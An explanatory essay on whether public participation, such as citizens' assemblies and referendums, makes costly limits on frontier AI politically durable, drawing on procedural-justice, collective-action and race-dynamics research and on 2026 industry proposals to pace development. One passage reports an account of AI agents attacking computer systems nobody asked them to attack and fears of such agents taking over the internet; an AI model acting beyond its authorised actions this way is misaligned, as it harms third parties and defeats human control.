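# Whether public legitimacy makes costly AI safety restrictions politically sustainable

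## What legitimacy, compliance and durability mean here

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first to sign the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.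 The signatories soon numbered more than 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. In March 2023 the institute had asked for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

The statement makes public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. But a ban that has to wait for a scientific consensus may have to last for decades, through several changes of government, and it would need public backing throughout. Some advocates of limits on AI therefore want the public involved from the start. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, argues that slogans cannot slow AI development but an assembly of ordinary people drawn from across humanity could.

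Public backing might give a government the right to impose a rule, persuade the people who lose by the rule to comply with it, or make repeal so unpopular that no later government tries. Somebody could believe in one of these effects and doubt the others. A poll is weak evidence for any of them. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait for a scientific consensus on safety, but this measured agreement with an idea before it had burdened anyone. Polls offer only broad indicators of how people would judge a particular proposal, as Frazier (2026) noted in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang.

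### Costly restrictions and who pays for them

A costly AI safety restriction is a binding limit on building or releasing AI that imposes real losses on companies, users or a country. A clear recent example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, which Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written its rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. A board of experts would advise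 the agency, but the summary gives ordinary residents no role beyond voting.

A capability limit is a milder kind of restriction. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on how intelligent their systems may become and put safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement would not bind a company that declined to join, so it would count as a restriction here only once a law or an enforceable treaty backed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for compulsory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Testing alone costs little, but it becomes costly when a failed test blocks a release, because the test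 then works as a licence.

The losses from restrictions fall first on developers, who give up revenue and perhaps their lead over rivals. Users wait longer for better products or never get them. A country that restrains its own companies risks falling behind one that does not. Landemore and Tang report that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules. The benefit is a prevented accident, which nobody can point to afterwards.

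### Legitimacy, perceived and normative

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the right body made a rule in the right way and that they ought to obey it. Researchers can measure this belief with a survey. A rule has normative legitimacy if it deserves obedience, whatever people believe. No survey can settle whether it does, and answers usually rest on an argument about what makes power rightful. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual arguments for democratic procedures, which are that open deliberation and self-government justify the use of power, that an equal share in decisions respects people's moral equality and protects them from domination, and that many minds may decide better than a few.

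A rule can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, as Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, but people still treated those constitutions as legitimate and later corrected the exclusion. Conversely, a carefully run assembly that hardly anyone has heard of may fully deserve respect without affecting what the public believes.

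Ovadya and colleagues make a similar separation in their checklist for participatory processes. Under "process quality" they ask whether participants represent the population, learn about the issue, reason together and reach a substantive decision, and whether the process can withstand manipulation and is transparent to outsiders. Under "trust" they ask whether the public knows about the process, regards it as legitimate and is willing to take part, and whether anyone can hold the organisers to account. A good score for quality supports but does not prove a claim to normative legitimacy. Most of the evidence about whether rules survive concerns perceived legitimacy, since people obey or vote because of what they believe.

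### Acceptance, compliance and durability

Acceptance is a person's stated willingness to go along with a decision. Compliance is doing what the rule requires. A rule is durable if its substance stays in force after governments, costs and opponents change.

Suppose a town votes to lower the speed limit on a residential road from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. One driver who voted against the change thinks the vote was fair and accepts the limit, but he fails to comply when he is late and drives at 45. Another driver thinks the council rigged the vote and does not accept the limit, but she complies because there is a camera outside the school. By the next election, most drivers accept the limit and observe it. Then shopkeepers who believe that slow traffic drives away customers fund a slate of candidates, who win and raise the limit back to 50. The rule was not durable, even though it had acceptance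 and compliance. If the new council had instead left the signs up and switched off the camera, the limit would have stayed in law but lost its practical effect. The same could happen to an AI law if a later government kept the statute but multiplied the exemptions or cut the regulator's staff.

The three also differ in how hard they are to study. A researcher can measure acceptance quickly with a questionnaire. Measuring compliance requires observing behavior that people may want to hide. Durability takes years to observe, and each rule has its own history. So there is far more evidence about acceptance than about durability, although durability matters most to people who want lasting limits on AI.

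### Ways for the public to take part

The main participatory processes differ in who takes part and in how much power the participants end up with.

| Process | Who takes part | How they are chosen | Usual length | Who decides in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who wants to respond | They choose themselves | Weeks or months | The body that asked |
| Referendum | All voters who turn out | Everyone with a vote may take part | A campaign, then a single vote | The voters if the result is binding, otherwise the legislature |
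| Mini-public | From about a dozen people to several hundred | Lottery, usually balanced by age, sex, education and region | A day to several months | The body that commissioned it |
| Citizens' assembly | Roughly 50 to 200 people | The same kind of lottery | Several weekends | The government or parliament that commissioned it |
| Deliberative poll | Several hundred people, sometimes thousands | Random sample | Often one weekend | The sponsor, who receives a survey of opinions before and after |

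In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California, the state's online programme, to every resident for a consultation on AI. The state published the results in October. Support was strongest for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI may be used. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news report based on the governor's release, the recommendations will help guide policy decisions. However, nobody has promised to adopt them, and the people who volunteered may differ a good deal from those who did not.

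A referendum has the opposite strengths. Every voter counts equally, and the result can be binding. A Swiss popular vote on a constitutional amendment is, whereas the 2016 British vote on leaving the European Union had no legal force until Parliament acted. However, voters choose between answers that someone else has drafted, and they don't have to study the question first.

Mini-publics try to supply that study. A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery (known as sortition), who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In 2024 Taiwan's government used one to respond to fraudulent online ads made with generative AI. It texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to match the wider population. They deliberated in tables of ten, and Tang recalls that a participant had to persuade the nine others at the table before an idea could go forward.

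A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, usually commissioned by a government and held over several weekends. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes the format, cites a database of 733 representative deliberative processes up to October 2023. The European Union holds its own version. In November 2026, about 150 citizens finished three months of work on democratic resilience and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which will inform its policy, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026), which uses the Commission's figures. Universities can convene assemblies too. A Swiss group that met in November 2025 wanted limits on AI's power to decide autonomously, but its organisers do not make law. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* lists them as the centre itself, a research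 hub at the University of Geneva and the group Demoscan. Some events called assemblies do not use a lottery, such as the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, a conference where Sanders spoke in September 2026.

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing material and time to question experts and talk in small groups, then survey them again. The result is the change in opinion, and the group does not have to agree. In 2022, Meta ran an online exercise of this kind with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in Meta's virtual reality platform. Meta kept the power to decide what to do with their answers.

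The most important difference among these processes is probably who makes the final decision, which Ovadya and colleagues rank on a scale from 0 to 5. Their example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people. At level 0, the company or regulator writes the rules alone. At level 1, a democratic process advises the authority, which chooses what to adopt. At level 2, the participants write rules that take effect unless the authority uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto them. From level 3 up, the result is binding. At level 4, the authority commits in advance to hold a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, and at level 5 it also hands over decisions about when and how such processes take place. Most consultations and assemblies are at level 1. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI system should follow, and it later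 used one of the resulting clauses to train a model that it released. The public seems to want assemblies to have more power than level 1 gives them. In a 2021 Sciences Po survey cited by DemocracyNext, majorities in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy thought governments should have to implement what assemblies recommend.

A recommendation from a mini-public, or a vote that follows one, becomes a deliberative mandate when the government treats it as authority to act, sometimes giving it more weight than the law requires. Participation suits some decisions better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly can say how much risk a society will bear and later judge whether officials respected that answer, but that it is too slow and has too little specialist knowledge to diagnose a technical failure. In an emergency, the paper argues,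 an assembly can help only by having already set the limits within which officials may act. On this view, the public could sensibly decide whether to have a pause and what would end it, and leave specialists to judge whether a given model is dangerous.

### The chain from participation to a lasting rule

The claim that participation makes costly limits last depends on a chain of three links:

1. Taking part, or knowing that people like oneself took part, raises the perceived legitimacy of the rule.
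2. People who think a rule legitimate are readier to accept it and to comply with it.
3. A rule that people accept and obey is harder for a later government or a determined opponent to remove.

The chain matters most for decision losers, the people who wanted the opposite of what was decided, because everyone else would go along anyway. Outcome favourability, or how far a decision matches what a person wanted, affects how people see the procedure, so winners tend to call a vote fair and losers tend to call it rigged. This is easy to mistake for an effect of participation, so researchers try to separate outcome favourability from procedural fairness, which is how fair people judge the way a decision was made, apart from its content. Real laws are harder to study because governments often hold votes they expect to win. A popular measure may last because it was popular all along, whether or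 not anyone voted on it.

The last link looks the least secure. Even if the public sees a rule as legitimate, that does little to sustain it if AI has low salience, meaning that it matters little to voters compared with other issues when they choose a government. Assemblies are also temporary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research has paid too much attention to these mini-publics and too little to the enduring publics that shape how people act together.

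Most of the evidence on this chain comes from rules that ordinary people had to follow themselves. A mask rule fails if millions of people leave their masks at home, and a carbon price needs millions of households and firms to pay it. In those cases, the people whose belief in the rule matters also have to comply with it. An AI limit puts the duty to comply on a handful of developers and on the governments that would have to enforce it. Users mostly have to do without something. They can evade the limit, perhaps by using a foreign model, but their cooperation cannot stop a company from training a system in its own data centre.

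Public acceptance would therefore have to influence AI companies indirectly, through legislators who fear losing votes, regulators with the power to punish, or customers and staff who object, and any of these groups could fail to act. The developers' own goodwill may not be enough either. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the pace of AI should ease, but Landemore and Tang argue that the companies cannot just agree to slow down, because the US and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other a strategic advantage. If they are right, even a limit that Americans consider entirely legitimate would depend partly on the Chinese government's choices to last.

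## Why a fair process might win consent and organised opponents might still prevail

People who lose a dispute are more willing to accept the result if they think the procedure was fair. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began testing this idea in the 1970s by putting students through simulated disputes. They distinguished process control, which is a disputant's chance to present evidence and arguments, from decision control, which is a say in the outcome. In a trial, the parties give decision control to a judge or jury but still argue their own case.

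In one experiment, the students played people accused of business espionage. Each received a verdict after either an adversarial trial, with an advocate for each side, or an inquisitorial one, in which the court ran the inquiry. Both players and observers preferred the adversarial trial. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the pair's book in 1977, were impressed that students in France and Germany, whose courts follow the inquisitorial model, preferred it too. But they doubted that college students were representative of adults in general, and they thought the experimenters had made the inquisitorial trial more extreme than those in any real European court.

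### From voice to obedience

Thibaut and Walker explained their results by proposing that people want to speak because it may get them a better outcome. In 1988 the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed the group-value model, in which people take polite, unbiased treatment as a sign that they are respected members of the community, so having a voice can matter to them even when it does not affect the outcome.

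*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a case that fits this model. In the 1980s New Jersey sent small car-accident claims to a quick, non-binding arbitration hearing, hoping to relieve its courts. Private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%, because people who would otherwise have settled chose a hearing instead. In surveys, they said telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning. A later study of arbitration in American federal courts found that litigants' decisions to accept an award depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was than on how much money they got.

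Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, extended the idea beyond the courtroom. In 1984 he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and a year later he interviewed 804 of them again. He asked about their views of the police and courts, their dealings with both, and how far they obeyed the law. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more, and people who thought the authorities' procedures were fair tended to see them as legitimate. Opinions of the authorities in the first year also predicted obedience in the second better than early obedience predicted later opinions, which suggests that belief in legitimacy comes first. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, admired the data but warned that several causal models might fit them, and that the two-wave results most needed repeating.

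This research suggests four steps by which voice might become obedience:

1. An authority lets people put their views before it decides, and shows that it has considered them.
2. People judge the procedure fair.
3. They conclude that the authority has a right to decide and feel obliged to obey it, whatever they think of the particular rule.
4. They comply even when nobody is likely to catch them.

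For a citizens' assembly on AI to win consent, the public would also have to feel that its members had spoken for them. Tyler's respondents were judging authorities they might deal with themselves, but almost nobody bound by an assembly's recommendation would have taken part in the assembly.

The last step looks weak even in Tyler's own later work. He and Yuen Huo asked Californians about their encounters with police and courts. Trust in the officials and fair treatment both predicted whether people accepted the outcome, with standardised coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. (A coefficient of 0.46 means that when trust is one standard deviation higher, acceptance tends to be 0.46 standard deviations higher.) For compliance, the coefficients were only 0.12 and 0.06. Tyler and Huo explained that fear of punishment can also make people comply.

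The effect of a fair process also shrinks at each step from legitimacy to acceptance to compliance. The political scientist James Gibson challenged Tyler with a 1987 national survey in which fairness correlated with legitimacy at 0.42 and legitimacy with acceptance at 0.15, but fairness correlated with acceptance at only 0.05. Tyler and a colleague replied that a causal chain would produce this result, since 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06. By MacCoun's account, the reply defended the causal order well. But it also means that a large improvement in procedure would barely change acceptance, and compliance is a further step away.

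Policing researchers have since become more cautious. Perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy are clearly correlated, but David Thacher, in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, found little evidence that efforts to treat people more fairly make them much more cooperative. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, value fair treatment for its own sake but make only modest predictions about its effect on obedience. Experiments that randomly vary the procedure can test the causal claim better than surveys can.

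### Consent that depends on other people

Tyler's account is mostly about one person's relationship with an authority. The political scientist Margaret Levi also considered how other people's behaviour affects compliance. In *The Contingencies of Consent* (1997), she argued that people are unlikely to feel obliged to comply when they believe officials have ignored or betrayed them, and that even willing people become less willing when they discover that others are not contributing. She called this contingent consent.

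Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, draws her main evidence from military service, where people who consent may die. She notes that English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers for the world wars, while French-speaking Canadians resisted. The French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they feared receiving orders in a language that some of them did not speak. They also held that the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded. Both groups lived under the same elected government, so a democratic procedure was evidently not enough to win the consent of people who already distrusted the officials running it.

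Levi separates trustworthiness, which a government earns by keeping promises, acting fairly and delivering services, from legitimacy, which also requires a justification that people widely share. She hypothesises that people who find a government neither trustworthy nor legitimate will obey only under coercion, while those who trust it but see no deeper justification will obey if it makes free-riders obey too. People who find it both trustworthy and legitimate will obey without coercion or assurance about others. She says that testing these hypotheses directly would be overwhelmingly difficult. An earlier study, *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009), used a survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries and found that those who saw their government as fair and trustworthy were more willing to defer to the police, courts and tax department.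 The survey measured only willingness, so it could not show whether they paid their taxes.

Her best case for participation comes from dockworkers' unions in the United States and Australia, which she studied with John Ahlquist. Members sometimes refused to load ships in protest at the Japanese invasion of Manchuria or at apartheid, risking their pay, jobs and even prison for people they would never meet. In the unions that could ask for such sacrifices, members voted on officers and contracts and debated what to do. Not all of them agreed with the decision, but almost all went along with it. Advocates of AI assemblies hope for something similar, though the dockworkers argued face to face in organisations they belonged to for years.

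The companies that an AI limit would bind may respond to a fair process differently from citizens who lose a decision. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) tested fairness theory on businesses by following Australian nursing homes through two government inspections against 31 standards of care. Homes improved more when managers felt that inspectors had listened to them and that their views had influenced the ratings. The other aspects of fairness, such as consistency and impartiality, did not predict improvement. Since the managers answered after the second inspection, some may have felt heard because they had just scored well. Even if the effect is real, it came from giving the regulated business a voice. A citizens' assembly gives the public a voice, and an AI company may feel no more bound by its decision than by the demands of a hostile lobby.

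### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to expect such a company to win. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) he argued that people who share an interest will often fail to act on it. If a campaign succeeds, everybody benefits, including those who did nothing, so each person does better by leaving the work to others. Olson allowed exceptions for very small groups and for groups that can coerce their members or reward them individually. Ostrom notes that his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

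Opponents of a restriction can have far more reason to lobby than its supporters, even when it benefits society overall. To take invented numbers, suppose a limit on AI gives each of 100 million people $50 a year in reduced risk, or $5 billion in all, and costs five companies $400 million a year each, or $2 billion. Society gains $3 billion a year, but few people would spend a week lobbying to protect $50. A single company could spend $100 million to secure repeal and still come out well ahead, even if its four rivals paid nothing.

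Olson's critics think he made large groups look too helpless. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out that a big group contains more people with unusual commitment or money, and a movement needs only enough of them to get started. This helps explain why Black Americans and women built much larger movements than small minorities did. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) describes a different challenge from the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, who argues that weak, diffuse groups can have a political advantage. In his account, the hard part of influencing policy is looking legitimate, and companies look self-interested, so they often need consumer groups or activists as allies. If he is right, a respected assembly could be very useful to politicians who want to take on AI companies, and to any company that favours a limit.

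In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who bears the costs and who benefits. When the costs fall on a few and the benefits go to many, as with pollution control or limits on AI, Wilson expected the policy to fail unless a skilled campaigner used a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. He called this entrepreneurial politics, and the usual example is Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars. Such a policy is vulnerable after it passes, when the campaigner has moved on and the new regulator deals with the industry daily.

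The influence of organised opponents therefore depends heavily on how closely voters follow an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan wrote their rules on hostile takeovers, which few voters follow. Managers' organisations mostly got the rules they wanted. They had expertise that legislators lacked, sat on the committees that drafted the rules, and explained the issue to journalists who relied on them. These advantages counted for less on executive pay, which made voters angry. An assembly may draw voters' attention to AI for a few months, but Culpepper's argument suggests that companies would do better once the debate had narrowed to the wording of a technical standard.

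In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes follows this kind of fight over clean-energy laws in American states past their enactment. She argues that legislators and lobbyists often cannot foresee what a law will do, which she calls the "fog of enactment". Opponents may let a law through because they underestimate it, then organise once it starts to cost them money. If they cannot persuade legislators directly, they work through party primaries, public campaigns and the courts.

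In Ohio, opponents of a renewable energy law prevailed even though clean energy remained popular. In 2008 the legislature voted almost unanimously to make utilities buy more renewable power. Legislators froze the requirement in 2014, and in 2019 they cut it and made customers subsidise two nuclear plants. Residents tried to force a referendum on the 2019 law, but failed to collect enough signatures against a well-funded campaign that warned of Chinese control of the power grid. The utility FirstEnergy had secretly paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, whom a jury convicted of racketeering in 2023.

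Levi also expects rules to erode, partly because special interests undermine them. In her account of American unions, private-sector membership fell from more than 35% of workers in 1954 to 6.4%, while employers campaigned against organising and 28 states let workers opt out of dues. She also blames the loss of manufacturing and the unions' own narrow aims. Congress never repealed the right to organise, but it came to matter much less.

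### What keeps a reform in force

Some reforms do last against organised opposition. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik asked why some American reforms survived and others were undone, and he found that passing a law did less to secure a reform than people thought. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and then abolished the board that had set fares and routes. New airlines entered, old ones rebuilt their networks around the open market, and soon hardly anyone with influence wanted to go back. The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. The industries that had lost their breaks kept lobbying, and the same congressional committees, which could still grant tax breaks, granted new ones.

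Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy changes the politics that follows it. Andrea Campbell's work on Social Security, the American state pension, is a standard example. The pension gave older people a reason to defend it and the income and time to do so, and they became one of the most active groups in American politics.

A pause on AI would do badly by this standard. Few of the people who benefited would know it, and the companies it restrained would keep the engineers and chips they needed to resume. A licensing system might do better. Inspectors and testing firms could come to depend on it for business, and companies that had already paid to comply might want to keep cheaper rivals out. Their support would make licensing more durable, though perhaps for reasons that have little to do with safety.

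Public demand may also weaken just because a law has passed. Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), compared American spending with answers to survey questions about whether the government was spending too much or too little. He wrote the relationship as

R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy that people want, P is the level they think they have, and R is their appetite for more. When the government raised defence spending, R fell, and when it cut spending, R rose. He found a similar pattern for social spending taken as a whole.

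Suppose the public wants AI rules of strictness 7 on a scale of 10 and has rules of strictness 2, so its demand for stricter rules is 5. After a new law raises strictness to 6, that demand drops to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. A poll taken before the law passed would therefore overstate how hard the public would fight for it later. People would want repeal only if the law had gone beyond 7. If companies then got the law weakened to 3, demand should rise to 4, but only among people who noticed. Weakening a rule through exemptions and staff cuts may therefore never revive public demand for stricter rules.

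### Whether a few may decide for the rest

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving a mini-public power over policy requires blind deference from everyone else, even if the assembly works perfectly. Its members start out resembling the population, but their views change as they learn and deliberate, and many citizens will end up disagreeing with the majority of members. Those citizens cannot know whether they would have changed their own minds, and they cannot vote the members out. Lafont still thinks mini-publics are useful for challenging majority opinion or drawing attention to a neglected issue, as long as the wider public then debates the matter.

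Lafont's critics reply that citizens already defer to others all the time. Mark Warren and John Gastil argue that nobody can study every issue, so people must choose whom to trust, and a balanced group with no careers or donors to protect is a better choice than most. Hubertus Buchstein favours giving assemblies binding powers, partly because people may not take part if their decisions have no effect. Others point out that a government can put an assembly's proposal to a referendum, as Ireland did on same-sex marriage and abortion. This answers much of Lafont's objection, since every voter then decides, but it also lets opponents of the proposal spend money campaigning against it.

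Lafont is writing about normative legitimacy, and people can defer happily when they should not. MacCoun describes a case in which lawyers had agreed a settlement but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair, and she then accepted the settlement. A government or an AI company could similarly use an assembly to make people feel heard about a decision already made. But if Lafont is right about how ordinary people will react, a later government could easily dismiss a limit on AI as the choice of 150 unelected people.

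### What each theory predicts

Fairness theory is about the many people who obey a rule and Olson's theory is about the few who try to remove it, so both can be true. A law might have wide consent and still be weakened in committee. The most informative cases are therefore costly rules that were adopted through a process most people thought fair, despite objections from a well-organised group that stood to lose, and that have been in force long enough for the government to change.

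| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | People who opposed a rule but thought the process fair accept it and obey it more than opponents who thought the process unfair | Opponents respond only to the outcome, or accept the rule in surveys and break it in practice |
| Contingent consent | Compliance falls when people see others breaking the rule unpunished, even if they trust the government | Compliance holds up despite visible cheating |
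| Collective action | Rules that cost a few firms a lot and help many people a little are the likeliest to weaken | Such rules last without a crisis or an organised group to defend them |
| Quiet politics | Business loses while the issue is in the news and wins back ground through technical changes later | Business wins just as often when voters are paying close attention |
| Policy feedback | A rule lasts if it creates groups that would lose by its repeal, or if its opponents adapt or disappear | Rules without such groups last just as long |
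| The thermostat | Demand for stricter rules falls after a law passes and rises if people see it weakened | Demand stays the same whatever the government does |
| Lafont's objection | People who disagree with a mini-public refuse to treat its advice as settling the matter unless a wider debate or vote follows | They accept its decision as readily as a parliament's or a referendum's |

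## Rival companies and rival states

A country could adopt a limit on AI through a process that nearly everyone thought fair, resist its own companies' attempts to weaken it, and still abandon it because another country was racing ahead. Unlike a speed limit, which makes a road safer whatever the next town does, a limit on building dangerous AI may do little for safety if a company abroad builds the same system six months later. The country that held back might even end up weaker than if it had never tried. On this view, even a very popular limit would lose support once voters saw the disadvantages of holding back alone.

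### Why each side might race

In this example, two rival companies or countries each choose between racing and pacing, which means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists the home side's first.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home paces | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Home races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival paces, home gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing. If the rival races, home gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. Home therefore does better by racing whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even a side certain that its rival would pace would still race.

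Now suppose that the home government has promised its voters, perhaps after a referendum, to pace as long as the rival does. Voters punish it with a loss of c if it races while the rival is pacing, but excuse it for keeping up if the rival races first. Racing alone is then worth 5 − c. If c is more than 1, this is less than the 4 from pacing together, so home does best to pace if the rival paces. If the rival races, home still does best to race, since 2 is better than 0. If the rival faces a similar penalty, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to.

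How confident must home be? If p is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth (5 − c)p + 2(1 − p). Pacing is better when

p > 2 / (1 + c)

With c = 2, home should pace if it thinks the rival has more than a 2/3 chance of pacing. The threshold falls to 1/2 with c = 3 and to 1/5 with c = 9. Angrier voters (a higher c) lower the threshold, but never to zero.

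There is some evidence that voters do punish leaders in this way. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, which he called an audience cost, and that this risk makes the threat more believable abroad. Michael Tomz tested the idea in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by asking Americans about imaginary crises. They approved less of a president who threatened force and backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. Participation might make the penalty larger, since players in laboratory games tend to respond better to a fine they have chosen than to one imposed on them. But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that the penalty shrank considerably when the president said new information had changed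 his mind. A government that wanted to abandon a limit on AI could easily use this excuse by citing intelligence about a secret foreign project, which voters could not check.

A mandate at home also doesn't change the rival's payoffs. Suppose c is 2 for the home government and 0 for the rival. The rival still gets 5 instead of 4 by racing if the home government paces, and 2 instead of 0 if the home government races, so it races. The home government knows this and races too, so each gets 2 even though voters have made the home government willing to cooperate.

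Voters could insist on pacing whatever the rival did. If they cut the government's payoff by 3 every time it raced, it would get 2 for racing alone and −1 for racing against a racing rival, so it would always pace. If the rival raced anyway, the government would get 0 and the rival 5. The limit would hold at least until the next election, when its opponents could point to what the country had lost. A mandate to pace only if the rival does avoids that outcome, but then opponents only have to persuade people that the rival is cheating to end the limit.

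A national law that fines any company for racing changes the payoffs for all companies in the country at once, so none has to trust the others' goodwill. A public mandate could therefore do a lot to restrain the race between American companies, provided the law survived their lobbying, but much less to restrain the one between the United States and China.

### What the companies proposed in 2026

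AI companies began asking for a slower pace in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international cooperation on how fast AI improves itself. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted more than promises from their employers because, under voluntary pledges, a company that stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. That company receives the payoff of 0 in the table.

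Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, joined them on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

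1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
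3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he added that the time would allow for public deliberation. He was not calling for a halt. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

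This agreement could be evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt and had only been waiting for each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more suspicious. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked why the industry should police itself at all. The leader in a race has a reason to favor a rule that holds everyone in their current positions. A company in fourth place might get much less than 4 from pacing, so the table's equal payoffs probably make a deal look more likely than it is.

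The proposals became more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law with embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on AI's capabilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that competition drives progress and that countries increasingly regard the most capable systems as vital to their security, but that people must keep control of their own future. They did not explain there why a country that sees these systems as vital would stop at the limits.

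Any such limit needs a measure that rivals can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he warned that loss leaves out everything a model gains from later training, that companies could game it, and that limiting it would push them to do more of that later training. So even two companies that wanted to cooperate had not agreed on what to limit.

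### Landemore and Tang's two races

In an essay published on September 23, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang describe a race between companies inside a race between the American and Chinese governments. Ending the race between governments would also expose the companies to regulation, because they could no longer argue that slowing down lets China win.

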